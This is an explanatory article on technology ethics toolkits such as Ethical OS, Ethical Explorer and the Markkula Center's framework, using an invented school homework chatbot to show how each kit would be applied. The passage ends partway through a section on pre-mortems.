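# Ethics toolkits for technology practitioners: what Ethical OS, the Markkula framework and similar kits offer, how they are used and whether they work

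## What an ethics toolkit is and whom it is for

An ethics toolkit is a packaged set of exercises, questions or procedures for finding and discussing ethical problems in a technology product. It is for practitioners, meaning anyone who helps make such a product, such as engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and founders. Some kits are card decks, workshop plans or forms to fill in, and many are software. Two of the best known are Ethical OS and the toolkit of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California. The Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, released Ethical OS in 2018.

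"Toolkit" is a loose term. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) groups ethics kits with first-aid kits and defines toolkits as "curated collections of tools and materials". Toolkit makers often prefer another name, such as framework, playbook or guide. The researchers excluded ethical oaths and bare lists of other people's tools from their study, and required specific guidance that a reader could act on. That is a sensible criterion, since a code of conduct can state a company's values without telling a team what to do about them.

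### Between the principle and the product

The example throughout is an invented homework chatbot that a company sells to secondary schools. The chatbot helps pupils with their assignments and keeps a record of each pupil's sessions, so that it can review a topic the pupil struggled with a month earlier. It also uses these records to score the pupil's risk of leaving school early, and teachers see that score beside the pupil's name.

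Everyone on the team agrees that the score should be fair and that pupils deserve privacy, but that agreement settles very little. The team still has to decide whether the chatbot should store a late-night message about trouble at home, for how long, and whether the message should count towards the score. It also has to decide whether pupils and parents can see the score, and whether it is worse to miss a pupil who is about to leave or to flag one who never would have. These choices come up one at a time during ordinary work and can easily pass for technical ones.

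Toolkits are meant to fill this gap. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, note that hundreds of ethics guidelines now exist, yet an engineer who knows that human oversight matters still does not know what form it should take, who should do it or at which stage. They cite a 2026 survey in which people reported particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. In their own training kit, small groups get a realistic case and a checklist for spotting issues. They match the most serious issues to seven requirements drawn up by a European Commission expert group (human oversight, privacy, fairness and so on), then choose remedies from a portfolio of technical and organisational measures. If time allows, they look for remedies that conflict. For instance, logging every score the chatbot produces would make the company easier to hold to account,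 but the company would also hold more data about children. The session takes three hours, half of it spent on the exercise. In early pilots, people had trouble even matching issues to requirements, which suggests that the difficulty starts before anyone has to design a remedy.

The move from guidelines to kits came partly out of frustration. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) list researchers' complaints that theoretical frameworks were too abstract, were hard to interpret, didn't help when values conflicted and had little effect on practitioners. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place tools between high-level principles and low-level formulas, such as the mathematical definitions of fairness. Principles are too general for a product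 team to apply directly, and most teams lack the expertise to apply a bare formula.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners and responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on the ethical and social effects of AI systems. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. In those from before 2023, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and many had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. In later studies, more participants already use toolkits and adapt them to their own work. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that even practitioners with RAI duties often lack the expertise or training to carry them out.

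The evidence for the trend in awareness is limited because most of the studies rely on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and the early and late studies mostly questioned different people. The researcher Vaast, whose work the review includes, avoided that last problem by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

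### The main kinds

Ethical OS is a foresight exercise. At its launch, Omidyar Network described three parts: fourteen scenarios about the long-term effects of technology, a checklist of eight "risk zones" (areas of social harm), and seven strategies for acting on what a team finds. Jane McGonigal of the Institute for the Future compared the future to a game that people can play in advance, and warned that those who wait for it to arrive will be too late to change it. On this view, harmful products mostly come from well-meaning people who did not look far enough ahead.

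The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics is less confident that looking ahead is enough. According to its *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, companies need more than mission statements and good intentions; they need to build ethical skill through practice. In *Ethical Toolkit*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor sets out seven tools for that purpose and wants teams to use them on a schedule, so that judgement improves with repetition. She compares this to security testing, where a company that hires people to attack its systems does not consider the money wasted when they find no way in, and hires them again.

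Cards and short team meetings are meant for people who may have worries and nowhere to raise them. Consequence Scanning, from the British non-profit Doteveryone, is a time-limited meeting for agile teams, which already work in short cycles with regular meetings. Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* explains that Doteveryone saw that teams had no dedicated time or method for raising concerns. In the meeting, the team answers three questions: what the intended and unintended consequences of a product are, which good ones the team wants to focus on, and which ones are not so good. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* page provides a manual, printed headings, prompts and case studies.

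Card decks can serve different purposes. Sadek and colleagues contrast Microsoft's Judgment Call, a game meant to build empathy, with the AI Blindspot cards from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which are more like a reference work, with examples, recommendations and people to consult for each blind spot.

Checklists and forms rely on procedure. A checklist is a fixed list of items, each to be marked done, not done or not applicable. An impact assessment is a longer written record of a system's purpose, the people it affects, its likely harms and the planned remedies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* has a table with a row for each stakeholder, meaning anyone the product affects whether or not they use it, and columns for potential benefits and harms. For the homework chatbot, the rows would have to include parents, who may never open the program. Forms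 are attractive because they do not depend on anyone's imagination or courage on the day, but a tired team can fill in every box without thinking. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge this risk in their own checklist and try to offset it with group discussion.

The most technical toolkits are software. Fairness software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, compares a model's results across groups of people. The chatbot team could use it to check whether the score wrongly marks pupils from poorer families more often than others. Interpretability software, such as LIME, estimates which inputs drove a model's output, so the team could use it to look into why a particular pupil scored high. Neither kind of software can determine whether teachers should have the score at all.

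Real kits mix these kinds freely. Ethical OS has a checklist inside it, and Prégent and Grinbaum's course is built around one.

### Who makes the kits, and for whom

Wong and colleagues give the most detailed picture of how these kits vary. In May and June 2021 they searched the research literature, and also searched Google as a practitioner looking for help might. They found 57 candidates and kept 27. The 30 they dropped included seven with few signs of use, five about systems other than AI and four for classrooms. Neither Ethical OS nor the Markkula kit is among the 27. The table gives their counts for makers, and for the most common and a few of the rarer formats and intended users. One kit can count several times in the same column.

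| Makers | Formats | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies: 16 | Documentation: 12 | Developers: 6 |
| Universities: 6 | Open-source code: 11 | Data scientists: 6 |
| Non-profits: 6 | Exercise or activity instructions: 7 | Designers: 5 |
| Open-source communities: 2 | Worksheets: 5 | Policymakers or government leaders: 3 |
| Design agencies: 2 | Guides or manuals: 5 | Advocates: 3 |
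| Government agencies: 1 | Checklists: 2 | Managers: 2 |
| Individual technology workers: 1 | Cards: 2 | Community groups: 1 |

The typical kit in this collection came from a technology company, and its users were technical staff. One exception is Design Ethically, a set of exercises for designers made by Kat Zhou, the individual worker in the table. Another is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington helped to make. It is for community groups rather than company staff, and consists of activities with questions to ask officials and vendors about an automated system. Kits also present ethics differently to different audiences, as a set of specifications to meet for engineers and as a business risk for executives.

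These numbers don't measure market share, because the researchers chose the 27 kits for variety and did not seek a representative sample. They also treated activity around open-source code as one sign that practitioners used a kit, and a workshop plan has no code to generate that activity.

A newer and much larger count gives a similar result. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, July 2026) analyses the 938 tools listed on 17 July 2025 in the public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The catalogue defines "tool" broadly, to include technical tools such as software, procedural tools such as guidelines and risk-management methods, and educational tools such as training programmes. Most of the tools are technical or procedural, and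 educational ones are the smallest group. Transparency is the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness (whether a system keeps working properly under strain). Far fewer tools deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability.

Papademas and colleagues infer from the shortage of educational tools that the field neglects training and culture. They may be right, but the catalogue is weak evidence because of how it is compiled. The OECD automatically imports popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classifies them as technical tools. It has no similar process for workshop plans, and a course that a company runs for its own staff may never appear on a public list. The automatic imports are a less likely explanation for the emphasis on transparency and fairness, because that emphasis also appears among the procedural tools, which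 are not imported this way.

In the same paper, Papademas and colleagues report that guidance is concentrated on testing and operation, with little for planning and design, and that the main intended users are data scientists, developers and business leaders. Both findings come from counts of only the 24 "trust marks" in the catalogue, which are schemes that certify an AI system or its maker against set criteria. One would expect certification to come late, so the counts don't show how common kits are for teams still deciding what to build, such as Ethical OS and Consequence Scanning.

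A place in the catalogue is no proof of quality either, since the OECD states that it does not endorse the tools.

### What practitioners lack

A kit needs to be tested for both usability and effectiveness. Usability is how easily the intended users can use a tool, and effectiveness is how far using it causes the result its makers wanted, in real conditions. Berman and colleagues, who found that published evaluations mostly test only usability, illustrate the difference with a form for documenting datasets. The form is usable if engineers can complete it properly in the time they have. If its makers wanted less misuse of data, the form is effective at a given company only if misuse falls there because of the form.

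The result to look for depends on what one thinks went wrong. Suppose the homework chatbot goes on sale and, a year later, some teachers have stopped putting effort into pupils with high scores. Perhaps nobody on the team had imagined a teacher giving up on a child because of a score. Perhaps somebody had, but could not weigh that danger against the benefit to pupils whom an early warning might help, or had no meeting in which to raise it. A compulsory review before launch, or a test showing which pupils the score wrongly marked, might have caught the problem.

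An engineer may also have foreseen all of it and said so, and the company may have launched anyway because it had promised schools a date. No kit can supply the authority to stop a launch, and Wong and colleagues criticise toolkits for giving little help with power at work. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of their 161 papers mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other development work. People who make, use and study toolkits therefore disagree about whether practitioners lack foresight, judgement, occasions to talk, procedure, measurement or power, and the choice of kit depends on the answer.

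## Ethical OS and Ethical Explorer, which ask teams to imagine future harm

The makers of Ethical OS think that practitioners concentrate on the problem they are trying to solve and rarely look for new problems they might create. Their argument appears most fully in HKS Spotlight's *Ethical OS Toolkit*, a case study from a Harvard Kennedy School programme that recognised the kit in 2020. They say that a team has to anticipate the long-term effects of two designs to choose well between them, and that a team that doesn't try is "guessing blindly".

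The makers of Ethical OS describe a "ten-year runway", about the time Facebook took to go from one user to a billion and Uber took to go from its first driver to its stock-market launch. They want companies to assess a technology at the start of this period, because by the end the product is in wide use and the company can only try to limit the damage. Marina Gorbis, who directs the Institute for the Future, says in its *Designing an Ethical Operating System* that "once something is built, you can't take it back."

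The ten-year figure is a rule of thumb. The makers chose examples that were already famous successes, and these show how long a product took to grow, which can be much longer than it took to hurt someone. The homework chatbot could do harm in its first term if a teacher reads a score and expects less of the pupil. The makers also give no figures for what early changes save. Still, it is hard to dispute that early changes are easier and cheaper. A company can remove the score from a prototype in an afternoon, but removing it after several hundred schools have organised their pastoral meetings around it would be slow and expensive.

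### The launch in 2018

Ethical OS came out on 7 August 2018, according to *Ethics Toolkit Aims to Forestall Harms, Abuses of Technology*, a Learning Guild article. *Constructing the Future of Social Work Tech Habits of Mind* (Bibbs, Wolfe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) credits the design to game designer and forecaster Jane McGonigal, disinformation specialist Samuel Woolley and technology entrepreneur Raina Kumra. Omidyar Network paid for the work. It also commissioned the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' materials, according to the center's *Ethical Toolkit for Technologists*, so the two best-known kits share a funder.

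The first release was a test version. Omidyar Network announced that nearly 20 technology companies, schools and startups were already piloting it, including Mozilla and the startup accelerator Techstars, but the announcement included no results from the pilots. Paula Goldman, who led Omidyar Network's Tech and Society Solutions Lab, said the industry's standards for reducing security risk had inspired the kit. Woolley said its purpose was to stop other people from corrupting a well-meant invention.

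### Scenarios, risk zones and strategies

Ethical OS is a free 78-page slide deck that includes fourteen scenarios meant as a warm-up. Its makers say that people who build technology are good at picturing success but also need to exercise their "shadow imagination", or their ability to picture what could go wrong.

A scenario starts from signals. Explore AI Ethics' *Ethical OS Toolkit* (2018), a guide for programmers and teachers, defines signals as examples of things already happening that might shape the future, and suggests looking for them in the news, scientific journals and social media. In *Risk zone 1*, a video from a course on technology ethics, Kumra starts from the signal that organised groups already spread disinformation on social media for political ends. Kumra then imagines a future in which nobody can tell faked video from real footage and anyone can manufacture proof of any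 claim. A team building a video-calling app could use that scenario to work out how callers would prove who they are.

Some scenarios stay close to their signals and others depart widely from them. *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance* (Lipsett, Becker and Dunagan, 2021) adapts the kit for governments and lists the reading behind each group of scenarios. In one scenario, police arrest a Black resident at work and question him for hours because facial recognition software has misidentified him. The reading list includes a 2020 *New York Times* article, *Wrongfully accused by an algorithm*, so the scenario closely follows a reported case. In another, set in 2032, an algorithm tells residents each week whether they may drive. Keeping 1% of commuters off the road each day has cut congestion and journey times by 40%. The reading list for this scenario includes a news story that traced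 gridlock to a few commuters, but the government orders are invented.

Next comes the checklist, which has 21 questions in eight risk zones, according to HKS Spotlight. The makers want teams to consider every question, including those that look irrelevant. A drone company, for example, has probably thought about privacy and weapons already, but it may not have thought about daily life in a country full of drones under an authoritarian government, so the makers send it to the surveillance zone. Although the makers call this a checklist, its items are prompts for discussion that a team cannot simply mark done.

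The table pairs each zone with the kind of question a team would discuss. Bibbs and colleagues wrote their questions for social workers, and Explore AI Ethics doesn't sort its questions by zone.

| Risk zone | A question to discuss | Who gives the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Truth, disinformation and propaganda | Does this technology spread falsehoods that could cause confusion, fear or harm? | Bibbs and colleagues |
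| 2. Addiction and the dopamine economy | Could the business model fuel addiction? | Explore AI Ethics |
| 3. Economic and asset inequalities | Does the community have reliable access to the technology? | Bibbs and colleagues |
| 4. Machine ethics and algorithmic biases | Do people whom the algorithm affects have any recourse? | Learning Guild |
| 5. Surveillance state | Do people know how others use data about them in making decisions? | Bibbs and colleagues |
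| 6. Data control and monetisation | What happens if someone's data leaks? | Explore AI Ethics |
| 7. Implicit trust and user understanding | Does the product do anything its users don't know about, and if so, why not tell them? | Explore AI Ethics |
| 8. Hateful and criminal actors | Could a malicious person use the product to hurt someone or commit a crime? | Explore AI Ethics |

The questions allow a team to decide that a worry is overblown. In *Risk zone 2*, another video from the same course, Kumra asks whether technology addiction is a real problem or the usual fear of anything new.

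The seven future-proofing strategies are actions that companies, investors, governments and the public could take together, and much of this is beyond what a single team could do. HKS Spotlight explains one example, the ethical bounty. Companies already pay outside hackers who report security flaws, and the makers suggest paying outsiders who identify social risks such as damage to mental health or democracy. They also imagine an annual ethical hacking convention on the scale of the hacker gathering Def Con.

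Paying people to predict harm is an attractive idea, but their predictions are hard to verify. A hacker can demonstrate a security flaw that the company's engineers can reproduce the same day, while a critic who warns that the homework chatbot will make teachers give up on some pupils can't demonstrate the harm before it happens. The company would have to decide which predictions deserved money, and it would have a reason to prefer those that cost it least.

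### A workshop at the Institute

The Institute describes using the parts together in a two-and-a-half-hour class that it ran with Stanford University's design school in Palo Alto on 2 April 2019. The 27 participants were students and alumni from engineering, economics, design and other departments.

They began at a long table of "artifacts from the future", which are objects made to look as if they came from a possible future. Lisa Kay Solomon of the design school spoke about how design shapes whole systems as well as products. McGonigal then introduced futures thinking and went through the eight risk zones, giving real signals for each.

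The participants then worked through the full checklist, each with a specific technology in mind, preferably one they were designing. They entered the type of technology in an online form and voted on which zone was most urgent. Disinformation and data control received the most votes. Because people had brought different technologies, the vote reflected the group's general concerns and could not show which risk was greatest for any particular product.

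For the last exercise, Solomon presented four of the fourteen scenarios. Each small group invented a technology to suit one of them and made an advertisement for it. The inventions included a virtual bodyguard against online hatred, a chatbot that imitated the user's favourite celebrity, and a service that would send a user's family a recording of the user pleading with them to vote.

The voting message is a good example of a product that sounds both helpful and manipulative. But the exercise had participants invent new products for a troubled future, and the Institute for the Future doesn't mention them going back to change the technology they had brought. It reports that participants left more conscious of their responsibility, but doesn't describe any measurement of this. A team with a product to ship would do better to spend the last hour on its own design.

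### The school chatbot in two risk zones

Suppose the homework chatbot's team does that and picks the zones on algorithmic bias and data control. For algorithmic bias, Learning Guild gives two questions from the checklist: whether people affected by the algorithm have any recourse, and whether the algorithm is transparent or a "black box". For data control, Bibbs and colleagues list four things to settle: what data the company collects, what it sells, what rights users have and how it protects the data. The team imagines the world ten years from now, when a pupil who is now fourteen will be looking for work. An hour of discussion might produce something like this.

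| Question | What the team imagines | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Do pupils have any recourse? | A girl who missed a term through illness scores high for years, and nobody tells her that the score exists | Show pupils and parents the score, and let the school correct the record |
| Can anyone see how the score works? | A teacher warns a father that his son may drop out and cannot tell him why | Show the main reasons next to each score |
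| What does the company collect? | A late-night message about trouble at home is still on file when the pupil is an adult | Keep the homework topics and delete private messages |
| What might the company sell? | The company fails, and the buyer of its records sells the scores to a firm that screens job applicants | Delete every score when the pupil leaves school |

The session has been useful because the team has found a harm that ordinary testing would never have revealed, one that falls years after the sale on an adult who no longer uses the product. The team has also found two changes it could make this week. One of its remedies may cause harm itself, because a fourteen-year-old who learns that a computer has predicted they will drop out might come to believe it.

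The kit has no method for ranking risks, so the team is left with four worries in no order of importance, and a team in a hurry will probably deal with the easiest. The Ministry of Justice's *How to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) describes a British government tool whose users score how likely each consequence is and how much it concerns them, combine these into a risk score, and write down an action. With that tool, the chatbot team would have to compare a fairly likely harm, the uncorrected score, with an unlikely but grave one, the sale to employers. The numbers would be guesses, but colleagues could at least see where they disagreed, and the team would finish with a task to do.

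### Ethical Explorer, the 2020 revision

Omidyar Network released a successor to Ethical OS in July 2020. *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack* (Drinkwater, 2020) describes a do-it-yourself kit with a field guide, eight cards for the risk zones and a blank card for a team's own concern, plus stickers in the physical version. A card is easier for an engineer to bring to an ordinary meeting than a 78-slide deck, which suits an afternoon training session.

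The zones changed as well. In *Ethical Explorer*, the software consultancy Thoughtworks lists them as surveillance, disinformation, exclusion, algorithmic bias, addiction, data control, bad actors and outsized power. Exclusion and outsized power are new names, while economic inequality and users' implicit trust no longer have their own zones. For the homework chatbot, exclusion would prompt the team to consider pupils with no internet at home. Outsized power would prompt them to ask what happens if one company holds the records of most teenagers in a region. Losing the zone on trust is a pity in this case, because pupils who confide in the chatbot don't know that it is also scoring them.

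A bigger change was in the intended reader. Ethical OS was meant for everyone from engineers to founders, and Explore AI Ethics includes a question for a company's board. Sarah Drinkwater, who directed the Omidyar Network programme behind the new kit, wrote for workers at startups and at small and medium-sized technology companies. She observes that some workplaces do not welcome open discussion of product decisions, and that leading one can be intimidating even in those that do. The field guide therefore suggests ways to start the conversation and win support inside the organisation. Built In's news report on the launch, *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide*, describes the kit as a way for engineers and product managers to make a business case for responsible technology.

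In 2018 the makers worried mainly that builders did not see far enough ahead. By 2020 they were also writing for people who already saw the problem and had to persuade a manager to care about it. A business case helps those people when the harm would also cost the company money, through a scandal or lost customers. It helps much less when the harmful feature is what sells the product. If headteachers buy the chatbot because of the score, for example, the business case favours keeping the score.

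Thoughtworks reports "some productive conversations" with the kit. Its assessment is worth more than a maker's because Thoughtworks used the kit, but it covers only the conversations.

### The 2021 playbook for governments

After the Institute used Ethical OS in workshops with public officials, the officials asked for their own version, which Lipsett and colleagues published in 2021. They interviewed leaders and experts in government, technology and business, and concluded that officials know very little about how to spot emerging ethical problems. They also found that employees had no clear and consistent way to deal with the problems they did spot, and foresight doesn't supply one.

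The playbook has five risk zones: law enforcement, public health, equity and inclusion, artificial intelligence, and climate. Each zone has one scenario set in 2022 and one in 2032. Users read a scenario without arguing over whether it is likely, decide what they would do, and follow the consequences on a decision tree. Then they discuss the result with colleagues and check it against the values of public service, such as honesty and stewardship.

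The tree is a simplified version of the Futures Wheel, a standard forecasting exercise in which people place a decision at the centre, add its direct consequences around it, then the consequences of those, and draw connections between them. Dunagan and Lipsett (2021), in *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance*, a blog post with the same title as the playbook, explain that they first included the wheel itself, but when experts and peers tried it, the written version needed either a facilitator or a long explanation. The playbook had to work without a trainer in the room, so the designers cut the wheel down to a tree with one good and one bad outcome at each stage. For a bad outcome, users write down how they would respond and what they could have done differently at the start.

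Lipsett and colleagues work through the false arrest as an example. The official creates an office that must approve any arrest based on facial recognition. In the good outcome, the office prevents most false arrests. In the bad one, investigations become so slow and expensive that police rarely use the technology, and the suggested remedy is to start with the most suitable types of case. Even the good outcome leads to problems later, as the office gains power, quarrels with the police and lets human bias back in. The exercise gets people to think beyond their first answer.

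The scenario's weakness is that somebody else has ruled out a ban before the exercise begins. The official's task is to propose guidelines to "counter the movement to ban this technology". One discussion question is about when governments should ban such systems, but a player who follows the instructions will spend most of the time improving a system that the activists in the story want to abolish.

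The scenario closest to the homework chatbot is fairer to its players. In 2032, a school district's software gives pupils lessons and careers advice, and two years of data show much better academic results. The president of the school board then discovers that the software steers pupils who depend on the district's free internet lounges towards lower-paid work. Hiring human counsellors for them would require closing 30% of the lounges or halving their hours. Either choice hurts the same poor pupils, and foresight can't remove that conflict, so by then the board needs a way to weigh one harm against another.

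Dunagan and Lipsett admit that a two-way tree hides complexity and that people disagree about which outcomes are good, but they think the simplification is worth it because it gets people started. That seems the right choice for a kit that strangers will use unsupervised. They also report what went wrong in a trial, which makers of such kits rarely do. The trial showed that people could not follow the wheel unaided, but it tested only usability, not whether people who use the tree make better decisions.

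### Who has used the kits

The largest figures come from HKS Spotlight, in text written before Ethical Explorer came out in July 2020. By then Juggernaut, an agency Kumra founded, had trained over 200 companies to apply the checklist to their products. The Institute had made Ethical OS the centrepiece of a five-course Coursera series on future thinking, and the series had trained more than 10,000 people. The Institute had also trained US mayors and the California state legislature.

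Another count of the kit's users hardly changed between 2018 and 2021. At the launch in 2018, Omidyar Network said nearly 20 companies, schools and startups were piloting the kit. The law firm Foley Hoag's *EthicalOS* rounded this to 20 companies. Three years later, Lipsett and colleagues wrote that nearly 20 "major tech companies, start-up incubators, and universities" had used it, and named Google, Intel, Stanford's design school, Mozilla and Techstars. These may be the original pilot users, described more grandly. The figure is hard to reconcile with Juggernaut's 200 companies "trained" unless "used" and "trained" mean quite different things, and neither source defines its term.

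These numbers all measure reach, and they come from organisations with a stake in the kit. A person who finishes a Coursera course may not work in technology. A company counts once whether it sent two employees to a workshop or reorganised its product reviews. None of these accounts names a product that a company changed or a law that legislators amended because of Ethical OS.

Outside assessments are few and mostly favourable. A 2020 study by Lilley and colleagues, cited by Bibbs and colleagues, saw strengths in using the kit early in development and in teaching. Bibbs and colleagues think it could be useful to social workers, though they call their paper an orientation and not an endorsement. They worry that the kit reflects the outlook of technology insiders, and cite a 2019 review by Watson, who doubted that the industry's own tools would address its larger ethical problems.

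### How well the approach has aged

McGonigal has warned that Silicon Valley could fall into "Post-Traumatic Innovation", in which people can imagine only the problems of the past. The same criticism applies to the eight zones of 2018. HKS Spotlight introduces the kit by citing fake news, propaganda bots and smartphone addiction as unpleasant surprises that nobody wants repeated, and the first two zones cover exactly those problems. None of the eight is about climate, which the Institute made one of its five zones in 2021. The eight zones also don't fit every problem with a modern chatbot. If the homework helper confidently teaches a pupil the wrong method, nobody is spreading propaganda and there may be no bias. A careful team could discuss the error under trust and user understanding, but only if it had already thought of the error.

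The makers have a fair answer to part of this criticism. At the launch, Goldman and Kumra conceded that "We can't predict the future" but argued that teams can still build in safeguards. The Institute says the purpose is preparation, and McGonigal adds that the futures that sound most ridiculous are the ones that catch people out. The scenarios and the blank card in Ethical Explorer are meant to help people think beyond the printed list, but the makers have not published an experiment testing whether they do.

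The complaint that nothing obliges a team to act is harder to answer. In *Ethical next steps*, the closing video of the course, Kumra tells viewers that change is hard, that small steps add up and that they should make sure they have "a pathway for ethics". Drinkwater's advice on winning support is more practical, but both still depend on persuasion. Bibbs and colleagues go further, asking for procedures in their own profession that encourage ethical use and for workers to be free to state concerns without fear of the consequences. They also recommend a pilot before adoption, because they find that organisations that have already spent heavily on a technology are more likely to dismiss or punish critics. They warn that without such arrangements a kit can become "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing.

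Neither kit shows clear signs of upkeep in 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Ethical OS Risk Mitigation Manual* (2022), a directory entry last modified in December 2024, links to an archived web page from December 2022 that belongs to the governance playbook. The Institut du Numérique Responsable's *Ethical os toolkit*, an entry in a European collection of tools, lists the same page as Ethical OS's official website. This evidence is indirect, and someone may still be maintaining the files. But a company that picks up either kit today has reason to assume that its questions have not been updated since release.

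The questions in both kits are old, but users can update them. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation lists Ethical OS under a licence that lets anyone adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. Drinkwater likewise invited users of Ethical Explorer to change it, and some have done so. The *Responsible AI Launch Kit* (2026), whose makers say that Ethical Explorer inspired it, is a team workshop built around new risk zones for AI products. Its makers want each team to finish with a concrete plan for reducing the risks it finds.

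## The Markkula Center's framework and toolkit, which train ethical judgement

After an Ethical OS session, the homework chatbot's team may have four worries but no way to decide which matters most. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics sees making such decisions as a skill that people learn by practising.

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics publishes two things that people often confuse. The Framework for Ethical Decision Making is a method for any hard choice, at work or at home. *Ethics in Technology Practice* is a set of materials for technology companies, released in August 2018 according to Omidyar Network's *Ethics in Tech* (2018). Its contents list includes the Framework, along with a guide to ethical lenses, a toolkit, case studies, a sample workflow, workshop slides and a list of best practices. A company that says it uses "the Markkula framework" may therefore have given staff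 a short list of questions or rearranged its whole design process.

### The Framework for Ethical Decision Making

The Framework is much older than the toolkit. Velasquez, Moberg and colleagues (2009) opened *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* with the question of whether a decision could damage a person or a group. In the Markkula Center's current version, last revised in November 2021, the first question also covers decisions that are "unevenly beneficial". That addition matters for the chatbot because an early warning helps most in schools with enough staff to act on it.

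The current version has five steps:

1. Identify the ethical issue, and ask whether it goes beyond what is legal or efficient.
2. Get the facts, including who has a stake, what the options are and whether anyone has consulted the people concerned.
3. Compare the options through six ethical lenses, each a question drawn from one tradition of moral theory.
4. Choose an option and test it by imagining how a respected person, or a public audience, would react to it.
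5. Carry out the decision, then look at how it turned out and what remains to do.

Kwan, McLean and Raicu explain in *Introduction to “A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making”* that users may have to go back a step. For example, a lens can reveal a stakeholder nobody had listed, and the team then needs more facts.

| Lens | The question, in brief | A point it raises about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
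| Rights | Which option best respects everyone's rights? | Pupils came for help with homework and never agreed to a score |
| Justice | Which option gives people what they are due? | Well-staffed schools can act on a warning, and others cannot |
| Utilitarian | Which option does the most good and the least harm? | Some pupils get help early, while teachers expect less of others |
| Common good | Which option serves the whole community? | Pupils may stop trusting their school with a confidence |
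| Virtue | Which option fits the sort of person I want to be? | The team might be embarrassed to explain the score to a pupil |
| Care | Which option takes account of people's relationships and feelings? | The school pays, but the pupil is the one who confides |

In *Ethical Lenses*, Vallor, Raicu and Green separate the similar-looking utilitarian and common good lenses by imagining a technology that makes most individuals happy by keeping them in a private euphoria. A utilitarian might approve of the total happiness, but the community would have fallen apart. They rewrite the lenses for technologists and give 36 questions across the six, with a few more about cultures outside the West. One of the care questions, about whom a company should mainly protect when its users and its paying clients are different people, fits the chatbot case closely.

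### Skill through habit

Shannon Vallor bases her argument for the toolkit on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on character. No set of rules covers every situation, so people have to notice which facts matter, feel the right concern about them and think of a fitting response. Vallor and colleagues call this ability practical wisdom. Following Aristotle, they hold that character comes from habit, so designers become honest by repeatedly reporting results honestly.

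Vallor, Green and Raicu's slides, *Ethics in Tech Practice Workshop*, make the same point by comparing ethical issues to birds, which are everywhere but easy to miss. People get better at spotting them with practice, and find it easier alongside others who know the area. If that is right, an engineer who first thinks about ethics in the week before launch will probably do it badly, however good their intentions.

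Vallor therefore sets four conditions for ethical practice in a company. It should be integrated, so that staff see it as part of good engineering, and explicit, because people overlook unspoken norms. It should also be regular, and operational, meaning that staff know what it involves in their own jobs and don't have to rely on their differing personal views. The chatbot company might meet these conditions by giving privacy a fixed place in every release meeting, naming the person who runs that part and recording what the team decides, whereas telling everyone to respect privacy would not be enough.

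Repetition is a limited way to train ethical judgement because feedback can be slow. The chatbot team may wait years to learn whether it judged a risk correctly. Repetition can also entrench bad habits, such as holding a perfunctory ethics meeting every month. Kwan and colleagues report that people who use the Framework repeatedly build up their ethical "muscles", but they give no figures. Vallor's best answer to slow feedback is the last of the seven tools, which gathers feedback from the people a product affects.

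### Tool 1: ethical risk sweeping

A risk sweep is a scheduled search for ethical risks. Vallor defines these as choices that may seriously harm people or other things of moral importance, such as ecosystems and democratic institutions, or that are likely to cause acute moral controversy. Including controversy is a little awkward, because Vallor also warns teams against mistaking ethical risks for public relations problems. A product can cause an outcry without hurting anyone, and people with no public voice may be harmed without one.

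Teams may miss foreseeable risks because they don't share the moral outlook of the people affected, because they look only for physical and economic harm, or because some risks become significant only when many small effects add up. Vallor advises teams to assume that their first sweep missed something, reward people who find new risks, and practise sorting risks as trivial, urgent, too remote to consider, or remote but too serious to ignore. The sorting helps a team set priorities, though it has no scoring system.

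Vallor illustrates each tool with an invented company. Company A makes wearable health devices, and its new employees spend half a day learning its ethical practices and the typical risks of such products, such as obsessive self-monitoring. Its project managers must then run a sweep at four stages:

- the initial proposal
- the prototype
- beta testing, when outsiders try an early version
- quality checks after the product ships

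Each sweep is a compulsory meeting, or its equivalent, at which every team member must present some risks. Managers must record useful contributions in performance reviews. They must also seek outside opinion at one or more stages, perhaps from a varied focus group or from critics who sign a confidentiality agreement. The team documents every risk, even a trivial one. A "no-go" risk ends the project, and the team plans how to monitor and reduce any other significant risk.

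Requiring everyone to bring a risk is clever, because nobody has to single themselves out by raising one. Giving credit for this in performance reviews is harder to do well. An employee could earn it by listing safe, minor risks, and a serious risk may threaten the plan of the manager who writes the review. A critic who signs the confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn the public if the company ignores the advice.

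### Tool 2: pre-mortems and post-mortems

Some disasters come from several small failures that would have been harmless separately. Vallor calls this a cascade, and a sweep that considers risks one at a time can miss it. Vallor borrows the remedy from medicine, where a team reviews an unexpected death to find out what went wrong. In many settings the team does this without assigning blame, so that people speak openly.

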